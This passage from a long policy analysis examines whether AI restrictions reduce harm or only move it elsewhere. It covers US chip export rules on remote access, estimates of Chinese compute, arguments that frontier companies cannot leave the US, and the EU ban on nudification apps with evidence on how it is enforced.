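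The 2027 forecast was made in October 2026, three weeks before the law changed. Before the change, Chinese firms could generally rent American chips abroad without a licence. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began mapping who was doing so in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. A new rule took effect on 19 November, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

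The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is less than a thousandth of what Chinese firms were renting in 2026. Data centres that share resources as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across linked sites.

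This rule covers American chips worldwide, so a data centre that uses them gains nothing by moving from Malaysia to a country with looser laws, whereas clinics could escape a national rule by crossing a border. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

The rules on rented access were still changing in early December 2026. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions, and the bureau was taking public comments until 19 January. It also maintained that some earlier deployments had been unlawful, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance. It also seems to leave a gap for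 clouds inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out that Chinese firms can rent from those too, but the bureau describes the rule as a response to data centres in third countries.

Much depends on government enforcement, because the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows. Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of whether Megaspeed was supplying American computing to Chinese customers after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its trade blacklist only on 23 November, after leaks had turned the case into a scandal. Downing reports that Nvidia has meanwhile set its own quota, which requires 51 percent of its overseas cloud partners'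 business to be non-Chinese.

### What the chip controls achieved

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales record to work out which chips would fill the racks. They estimate that the site would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest.

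The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, so the true share could be about 3 to 12 percent. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But this compares single sites, and a country could have as much computing as another in many smaller buildings.

Huawei also trails Nvidia in total production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and that export controls limit its most important ways of growing. One of these is getting more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand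 outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had so few chips to spare that it shelved its overseas sales. So for now, other countries can't easily replace restricted American chips with Chinese ones.

Chinese developers use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' requests is easier to spread over weaker chips than training a new model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei hardware, along with Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

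It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that both limited capital and export controls hold Chinese labs back. Without the controls, those labs would have bought more Nvidia chips, but perhaps not as many as American companies with much larger budgets.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, gives the most useful numbers for a forecast. For each of two policies, it compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

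| Policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows well | Lead in 2030 if it grows poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and no more licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement would raise the American lead over China in computing in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If American computing is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would cut China's computing in half. By this estimate, about half of China's computing in 2027 would come through channels that the United States could close. The controls have made computing scarce and expensive for Chinese developers, but they have replaced a large part of the lost supply in other ways.

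The scarcity has not kept Chinese developers from producing good models, and the best open-weight ones are only months behind. It probably limits how many large training runs they can attempt and how many users they can serve. The kind of displacement also matters, because the United States can still cut off a Chinese firm that rents Nvidia chips in Singapore but not one that has switched to Huawei chips.

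### Did the controls push Chinese developers towards open models?

Jin and colleagues argue that scarcity also changed how Chinese developers work, because open-weight models become more valuable when foreign chips and services are uncertain. To test this, they counted forks on GitHub, which are copies of public projects that developers make to use or change, in the weeks around four American policy events. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series associated with China, or about one extra fork a week for every 7 projects. In the American series they rose by 0.012, or about one for every 83.

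The difference fits the researchers' explanation, but it is a correlation, and they describe it as an association. Their data do not record where developers live. They assigned every fork made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so unless the researchers converted the hours, their Chinese series includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York.

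The choice of events is also a problem. One of the four, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, subsidised American chip making and was not an export control. With only four events, one coincidence can move the average. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the tightening of December 2024, and that launch would have drawn Chinese developers to open models whatever the United States did. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software, which accounts for general rises in activity but not for rises caused by exciting news about language models.

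China's government had also been promoting open-source software since before the chip controls. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that Chinese research on efficient computing grew faster than American research after 2022, because it compares numbers of papers and China's output of AI papers was rising quickly overall. The study is a reason to expect some shift towards open models after a restriction, but the 0.143 figure can't be used to predict the size of the next shift.

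### Can a frontier company leave the United States?

Chinese developers have moved their computing abroad while staying in China. An American developer that disliked new rules might instead want to move the whole company. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US government could stop such a move and probably would. The paper considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether, which would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

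Chips are the biggest obstacle to moving a frontier AI company out of the United States. Moving them abroad counts as an export even if the company sells nothing, so the president can forbid it without asking Congress. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions, out of buildings that the government can easily watch. Leaving the chips behind would not help much, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The government could also press chip makers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply the company abroad.

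Money and intellectual property raise similar problems. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks the loss of a frontier company would qualify. A court has ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood considers that case different because tariffs are taxes, while blocking transactions is a prohibition. The same law binds other firms, so a bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped with the move would risk prosecution, and nearly every large foreign bank wants to keep doing business in America.

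Staff could leave as individuals, but Redwood doubts they could compete from memory alone, without the chips and the code. It also expects strong political support for stopping a developer from leaving, since the government had threatened to end all of Anthropic's defence contracts merely because the company disputed the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models.

The first objection to this argument is that the government has not been very determined about chips. It has licensed sales to China, smuggling continues, and American companies are helping to build large data centres in the Middle East. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American firms and that the government can stop them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. Redwood seems right about motives, but the Megaspeed case suggests that a company with good connections can delay enforcement for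 months.

Another objection is to Redwood's claim that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. The November 2026 rule formally removed the January 2025 export classification for model weights, and no similar standing rule now covers them. The government could still act case by case, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, so a company planning to leave couldn't rely on the absence of a standing rule.

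A company might also move only its headquarters, for example to Europe, and keep renting American data centres. This would be much easier, and it might change which country taxes the company or which courts hear its disputes. But the company would still be within reach of American law, because the government could order its cloud provider to cut it off.

The best objection is that a company could move gradually. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so it could place each new generation abroad and never ship the old ones. Redwood answers that the government would notice and that the company would still depend on American banks and suppliers. I find this answer less certain than the rest of the argument, because officials would have to object to many small decisions that each look like ordinary business. But foreign data centres that American companies own remain under American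 law, so the company would also have to change suppliers.

No frontier company has tried to leave, so the argument relies on legal powers and predictions about politics. The argument is strongest for a sudden departure that defies the government and weakest for a slow one that the government tolerates.

### Small firms and individual staff

Few of Redwood's obstacles apply to a small developer. It rents its computing, so it has no chips to export, and its code and weights fit on a few disk drives. A dozen engineers with visas can resume work in another country within weeks. Their departure would get little press coverage, and politicians would have less reason to stop it.

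The November rule even gives small Chinese developers a reason to move abroad. It applies based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as well as Alibaba itself. A start-up that truly moved its headquarters to Singapore would fall outside that wording.

A country would still have some power over a firm that moved abroad. The founders have families there, some employees usually stay behind, and the technology may fall under the country's export law. China used its export law in this way in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business. A small firm may therefore find it easy to leave but much harder to sell itself to a foreign buyer afterwards.

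Individual researchers move even more freely. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral, a French developer, in 2023. It has since bought American chips, and the American government has not tried to stop it. Restrictions on foreign nationals could speed up such departures. The June 2026 order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models their company had built, and some of them may have wondered whether to stay. A forecaster should check for resignations after such an order rather than assume them.

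### Threats to leave California or the European Union

Companies that threaten to leave usually stay. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened offices in several EU countries and in 2025 signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

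Companies did hold back products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a model in the EU that handles images as well as text, because the rules were too unpredictable. For a forecaster, these cases are about users, because Europeans who wanted the products had to do without them, use a rival or get round the block, while the companies' staff and data centres stayed where they were.

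An AI company can leave California far more easily than it can leave the United States, because export controls don't apply between states. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in the state. This is weak evidence about what a strict law would do, since the narrower one placed little burden on them. It does suggest that talent, investors and offices matter more than a moderate rule when a company decides whether to leave.

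Redwood notes that AI companies have resisted regulation before by threatening to relocate. If its argument is right, that threat is weak against the federal government but stronger against a single state.

### What is hard to move

The table gives a judgement for each part of the supply side. The times assume the owner wants to move and the home government objects.

| What would move | Difficulty | Likely time | Main reason |
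|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | None | Hours | Anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall them |
| Weights of a closed model | High | Depends on theft or the owner's choice | The owner guards them, and a government can forbid the transfer |
| Individual staff | Low | Weeks to months | They need a visa and a job, but cannot take chips or code |
| Small companies | Low to moderate | Months | They rent computing, but the home country may still control staff and technology |
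| Chips in small lots | Moderate | Weeks to months | Smugglers can hide thousands, at a high price |
| Data centres | Very high | About two years for a new one | Buildings, power and cooling stay where they are |
| Frontier companies | Very high | Years, if at all | They need millions of chips, and banks and suppliers obey the same government |

The resources needed to train a new frontier model are the hardest to move, and those needed to use a finished model are the easiest. A restriction on training can therefore hold for years, while a restriction on use may fail as soon as someone publishes comparable weights. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that the American chips and cloud services that give the United States its lead also give Chinese models a platform to spread.

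Large data centres also give more warning than anything else in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and the first building started operating in June 2025, so anyone watching by satellite had twenty months' notice. If frontier training were about to move to another country, observers would see the cleared land, power lines and cooling towers well before a model appeared.

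## Choosing a restriction that reduces harm and does not only move it

A government that expects some use to move must still choose where its rule will apply. It can regulate what happens on its territory, what its residents receive from anywhere in the world, or the intermediaries that providers depend on. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe the choice as a three-step game. The government starts with a rule about conduct inside its borders, where it can detect and punish violations most cheaply. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to activity abroad.

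Evasion here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the first one. This is hard for a car maker, because customs officers can stop cars at the port, but easy for a digital service. Google scanned books in the United States, where European copyright law did not apply and the company could rely on the fair-use defence. It then offered the resulting search service to Europeans.

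Governments can respond by extending their laws abroad. In 2018 the US Congress required American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to turn over emails held in Europe. The November 2026 rule on renting American chips abroad is a similar response. Lancieri and colleagues think companies evade less often than they could because they expect this response.

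A country that attracts people and companies evading restrictions elsewhere gains jobs and exports, so its government has a reason to keep its rules light, as Ireland did for technology companies within the EU. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional cooperation among countries that share interests. They don't expect worldwide harmonisation or a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply one strict market's rules everywhere. Anyone designing a restriction should therefore assume that at least one country will stay permissive.

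The three steps leave out users. Someone who downloads a foreign model's weights can get around a restriction even if no company has relocated or broken a rule.

### Rules tied to the market a provider serves

The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that serve the Union. A company cannot avoid this kind of rule by moving its servers, as it could with a rule based on location. It would have to give up its customers in the EU or ignore the law.

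Large companies mostly comply with market rules or hold products back, as Google and Meta have done in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues report, in a shorter article on the same research, that Apple has too. Market rules work poorly against providers with no office, staff or bank account in the market, as with nudification services.

A nudification service is a website or app that uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. These services are as small and mobile as stem cell clinics, but they harm the person in the photograph, usually a woman or girl, who never chose to use them. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), identified 181 such websites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The first few images are often free, and later ones can cost as little as $1.

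The EU banned these services from 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems placed on the EU market for this purpose and general systems without reasonable safeguards. A chatbot that can edit photographs is therefore legal only if its provider takes steps to prevent such images. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

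*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites could still be opened from Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent.

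*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the only one of the ten sites that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One site on one day is weak evidence, but it fits the theory, because an EU government could act directly against its operator.

National authorities enforce the ban, and some countries were better prepared than others. Koever (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Germany's regulator received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties. Austria had not yet named an authority, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). The European Commission meanwhile sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, which it can fine far more easily than an anonymous website.

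### What the traffic figures show

Three days of enforcement cannot show whether the ban works, but the earlier figures provide a baseline. They also show how easily an evaluator could reach the wrong conclusion.

| Period | Sites counted | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites that Indicator tracks | Just over 10 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten largest of ISD's 181 sites | About 54 million on average |
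| October 2026 | The ten most visited sites before the EU ban | 38 million, of which 6.3 million came from the EU |

The first figure comes from *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), published by Indicator, which investigates online deception. Each row counts different sites, so the table can't reliably show how traffic changed, even though the October 2026 figure is almost four times that of October 2025 and almost a third below that of the previous winter. ISD's list, for example, includes general image editors and face-swapping tools that lack safeguards.

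An evaluator of the EU ban should fix the list of sites now and compare their visits from the EU with those from elsewhere each month. A fixed list will miss operators who reopen under new names, so the evaluator should also draw up a new top ten each month. If visits to the fixed list fall while visits to the new list stay level, users have moved to other sites. VPN use will make the fall in EU visits look larger than it is. The EU supplied only about a sixth of the visits in October, so most of the trade would continue even if every European user obeyed the ban.

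Indicator found that visits to the ten sites it studied rose 4 percent in the six months to October 2025. During that time, the United States made it a crime to publish such images without consent, and Meta sued the company behind one group of apps. These measures did not shrink the trade, though traffic might have grown faster without them.

### Intermediaries

If a government can't reach the operators, it can press the companies that bring them customers and money. The best companies to press depend on how users arrive, which ISD measured for the ten largest sites in its study.

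| How visitors arrived | Share of visits (percent) | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5 | Hosting companies and domain registrars |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0 | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 16.1 | Search engines that list those websites |
| Social media | 3.6 | The social media platforms |
| Display advertising | 2.7 | Advertising networks |

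Advertising gets much of the attention, but without visits from social media and display advertising, the ten sites would have directly lost at most about 6 percent of their traffic. The indirect loss would probably be larger, because some people who now type in the address first saw the site in an advertisement.

Advertising matters more to a new site that nobody has bookmarked. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* describes such a case. Meta removed the advertisements for the site's three known domains after a journalist reported them, but about 230 copies promoting a fourth domain were still running. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) reports 11,336 such advertisements since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them, but an advertisement can bring visitors to a site until it is removed.

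Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against the company behind the CrushAI apps, which is based there, to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms. Yet some nudify advertisements in 2026 came through one of Meta's official sales agents in China, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Meta has more control over such an agent than over an app developer in another country.

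App stores can remove a product completely, but they have to keep checking. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps made specifically for nudification in Apple's and Google's stores, though nudification websites were easy to find by search. ISD easily found such apps in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer showed them. Nobody has measured whether the apps' users then went to websites.

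Cutting off payments worked with Israeli transplant patients because a few insurers paid for almost all of them, but nudification sites have more ways to collect money. ISD found mainstream payment services on some of the 181 sites, though it did not check whether they worked. When it followed the payments on 28 sites, many card payments went through cryptocurrency businesses, and other sites used in-app currencies or private individuals who accepted money on their behalf, so banks could not easily see what the payments were for. Pressure on payments probably still raises costs and puts off customers who distrust cryptocurrency, but it does not stop the free images.

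Search engines are a more promising place to intervene. They bring a quarter of visits directly and also lead people to articles that rank the "best" undressing tools. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that search engines drop every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it. It also recommends legal duties for app stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars, because most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites that escape the EU's strictest platform rules. Search measures would not stop users from reaching a site they already know.

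Lawsuits against operators have led some sites to close. Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* reports that 11 sites had shut, "at least in California", that two defendants had settled, and that the city had still not managed to serve papers on another. The closures may not extend beyond California, and a site that blocks one state is still available to everyone else.

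### When a large site closes

The best evidence on what happens after a closure comes from MrDeepfakes, a large forum for fake pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many members of Reddit's deepfake community moved there after Reddit banned the community in February 2018. MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent.

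*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers three other sites over the next 23 weeks. It compares posting in each site's deepfake sections with a synthetic control built from the site's other pornographic sections. One forum had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than the control predicted and about 111 more newly active contributors. A second site had about 103 more AI-generated posts a week. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan had about 3,300 more posts a week, and 86 percent of 1,000 sampled opening posts from the board asked for fake sexual images.

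Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure mainly moved the activity, but the increase seems too large for former MrDeepfakes users to account for most of it. MrDeepfakes had recorded about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The first forum's increase alone was more than five times that, a large gap even if MrDeepfakes was busier in its last years. AI image tools also became better and cheaper in 2025, which would raise deepfake posting faster than posting of other pornography regardless of what Congress did. The first forum began growing in March, before the House vote, and a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act that month may also have had an effect.

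The study is therefore good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce posting on these sites, but weak evidence about how many users moved. It also ends in September 2025, before American platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, as they do now.

A company can achieve more by restricting a product it controls. In January 2026, after users made sexualised images of women and children with Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, its developer limited image editing to paying customers and then added safeguards. ISD counted more than 428,000 requests to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November and the end of March. Most came before 12 January, and there were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. News coverage was also fading, so the decline cannot be attributed entirely to the safeguards. ISD's figures also do not show how many of these users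 went to a nudification site instead.

### Verified access for defenders

A provider can limit a dangerous ability to people it has vetted instead of withdrawing it from everyone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems, led the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. After the June order shut Mythos 5 down, the government used vetting to bring it back.

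Vetting gives legitimate users less reason to look for a substitute and gives the provider a record of who did what. Its value depends on how many defenders it admits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted model helps attackers cause 10 break-ins a month and helps defenders prevent 20. If the provider shuts it down, half of the attackers' use and 30 percent of the defenders' use continue with substitutes, so attackers cause 5 break-ins and defenders prevent 6. The net benefit falls from 10 to 1. Vetting keeps the attackers at 5, provided none of them passes the checks, and each 10 percent of the defensive work it admits prevents another 1.4 break-ins. In this example, vetting beats unrestricted access only if it admits at least about 65 percent of the defensive work.

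The vetting in June probably fell well short of that, since the government approved only American organisations. Large firms pass vetting easily, but volunteers who maintain widely used software, hospitals with one security employee and foreign companies often do not. They are also the most likely to turn to an open-weight model. A vetting scheme therefore needs a route for small applicants and a time limit on decisions. It also needs checks after admission, because criminals can steal an approved account.

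### Short delays with a stated purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

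Unlike a ban, this delay applies while the model is still inside the company, so customers lose nothing and have no reason to switch. The concern is that a rival developer that does not wait can catch up. If the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models on hacking tasks applied to research in general, a leading laboratory that delayed by 60 to 90 days would lose between a quarter and three-quarters of its lead over a Chinese rival that kept working. The loss would recur with each much stronger model.

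The gaps between American AI companies are smaller, so they would accept the wait only if it applied to all of them. A federal law could do that, and frontier companies could not easily leave the country to avoid it. Officials would need evaluators inside the companies, because nobody outside can see what a company does with an unreleased model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, since Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators that a new competitor could not. Applying the duties only to companies that train the strongest models would address this, and would bind Anthropic first. A harder objection is that two or three months may be too short to repair a fault that testing reveals. A waiting period helps only if something must happen before it ends.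 The FDA's grace period for stem cell clinics set no such condition, and the number of clinics grew throughout it. A delay rule should therefore name the tests and the results that would extend the wait.

### Limits on foreign open-weight models

In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, Americans debated limits on foreign open-weight models. A government could stop its own agencies from using such models, forbid domestic companies to host them, or forbid people to download them.

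Rules for public agencies are easy to enforce and affect few others. Rules for hosts would be effective because most users lack the equipment to run the largest models themselves, but they would also disrupt much ordinary work. Chinese models handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter in June, and their customers would have to move to American models or to hosts in other countries. Defenders such as Hugging Face's security staff would also lose a tool.

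A ban on downloads would be nearly impossible to enforce, since one copy abroad is enough to supply everyone. Models moved in this way on a small scale after CivitAI, a site for sharing customised image models, voluntarily stopped hosting those that imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites investigations suggesting that about 5,000 of these models then moved to Hugging Face, which also forbids harmful uses but depends on users to report them. That is only about a seventh of the almost 35,000 such models that researchers had earlier found publicly available, mostly on sharing sites, but the models people wanted most may have been the first to move.

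European lawmakers instead targeted people who alter open models. Koever explains that under the nudification ban, someone who deliberately alters such a model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as though they had built a new system. The original developer is not liable for every misuse, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned would stifle open research and favour large companies. The rule makes sense for businesses that sell altered models, but it does little against anonymous ones. Mantzarlis and Shultz found at least two nudification sites that sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight family, and were still online when the ban began.

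### Agreements between countries and companies

If the places with good substitutes adopt the same restriction, users have nowhere better to go. Transplant tourism shrank quickly after Israel, China and the Philippines all tightened their rules within a few years. For AI, the United States and China matter most, and neither signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call can help its members share information, but it does not take any substitute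 for a restricted AI system off the market.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed, under the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is to issue minimum standards for internal controls a month later. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so a customer who dislikes one company's safeguards has fewer lax American alternatives. It does not cover Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models are the most likely substitutes.

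Agreement is easiest on modest duties. CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them require developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. Stricter proposals have done badly. A California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down entirely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the later state bills that CSIS examined repeats the requirement. Governments can therefore agree on rules that give companies little reason to move, but those rules also restrict little. Shared incident alerts might still be worth having, because a country could then learn when users it had blocked turn up elsewhere.

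### Restraint by providers in permissive places

A provider may restrict its own models even when its government does not require it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

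The filtering took back less than a fifth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Forecasts of displacement should use the 81 percent figure, because it describes the substitute users can get. Filtering is still valuable because users can undo a downloaded model's trained refusals at little cost, but to restore missing knowledge they would have to collect the material and train the model on it, which probably takes more skill and money. Filtering also affects every user in every country, including those who run the weights at home, which an American or European ban does not.

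Moonshot's reasons are not clear from the release. American security agencies had accused it in September of copying American models, and foreign customers may prefer a supplier that shows some care. To protect their reputations, permissive countries have sometimes chosen not to loosen their medical rules, and companies may show similar restraint. That restraint can end as soon as a competitor gains customers by dropping it. Other governments can strengthen it by testing foreign models and publishing the results, as the British and American institutes did for Kimi K3, and by allowing filtered models where they would exclude unfiltered ones.

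### The case for restricting when use leaks

A restriction can reduce total harm even if some users move elsewhere, especially if the places they move to are no more harmful. For nudification, the harm ratio is probably close to 1, because a fake image hurts the person in it about equally whichever site produced it. A restriction on nudification therefore helps if it leads more people to give up than to start.

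Many of those users would probably give up fairly easily. Koever points out that the tools are now simple enough for children, and many victims have been schoolgirls whose classmates made the pictures. A boy who finds an undressing app in his phone's app store may not search for an offshore website and pay it in cryptocurrency. Determined abusers will, but deterring the casual ones would still greatly reduce the number of victims.

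Restrictions that people can get around also delay misuse. A limit that holds attackers back for four months is useful if software makers spend those months repairing the flaws the attackers would exploit. A domestic rule also gives victims someone to sue and lets officials act against local advertisers, hosts and payment firms, even when the main operator is out of reach.

### The case against

American laws against online sex trafficking provide the best historical warning. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two bills that Congress passed in 2018. Two large advertising sites closed within weeks, but within months sellers were posting more sex advertisements and offshore sites were receiving more visitors. The researchers found no effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. The replacement sites were outside American jurisdiction, so the police could not demand their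 records.

The same could happen with AI, where a person who switches to downloaded weights leaves no records with any provider. Restrictions also burden honest users with refused requests and identity checks, and agencies rarely count these harms when they report success.

These drawbacks are a good reason to reject a restriction when determined users cause most of the harm, a comparable substitute already exists and the restriction would not delay them. That argument is weak for nudification services, which have few legitimate uses and get much of their demand from casual users.

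The table lists a suggested starting point for each of four kinds of harm, and what an evaluator should watch for. These suggestions are judgements, and the evidence is strongest for the first row.

| Source of the harm | Restriction to try first | Sign that the harm is only moving |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users of small commercial sites | Duties on search engines, app stores and hosts | Visits to a fresh top-ten list stay level while the old list declines |
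| Users of a large company's general model | A market rule requiring safeguards | Requests to that model fall while services without safeguards grow by a similar amount |
| Organised attackers who need the newest abilities | Verified access, with a short delay before wider release | Attackers use a comparable open-weight model before defenders have repaired the flaws |
| People who alter downloadable models | Filtering before release, backed by public testing | Altered copies regain the missing ability and spread |

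Officials should choose the sign, and the level at which they would change or drop the rule, before it takes effect.

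## A worked forecast for a limit on models that find software flaws

Suppose a country requires developers to get a licence before they offer the public a model that is strong at finding software flaws. The developer of the strongest such model is based there, and no other country has a similar rule. The rule applies to that developer wherever its customers are, and to foreign providers serving the country's residents. Older models stay on sale, and under the first draft of the rule the licensing office approves nobody for a year. If the country had no leading developer, its own defenders would lose access to the model under the same rule, while foreign attackers could still use it.

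### The harm and its baseline

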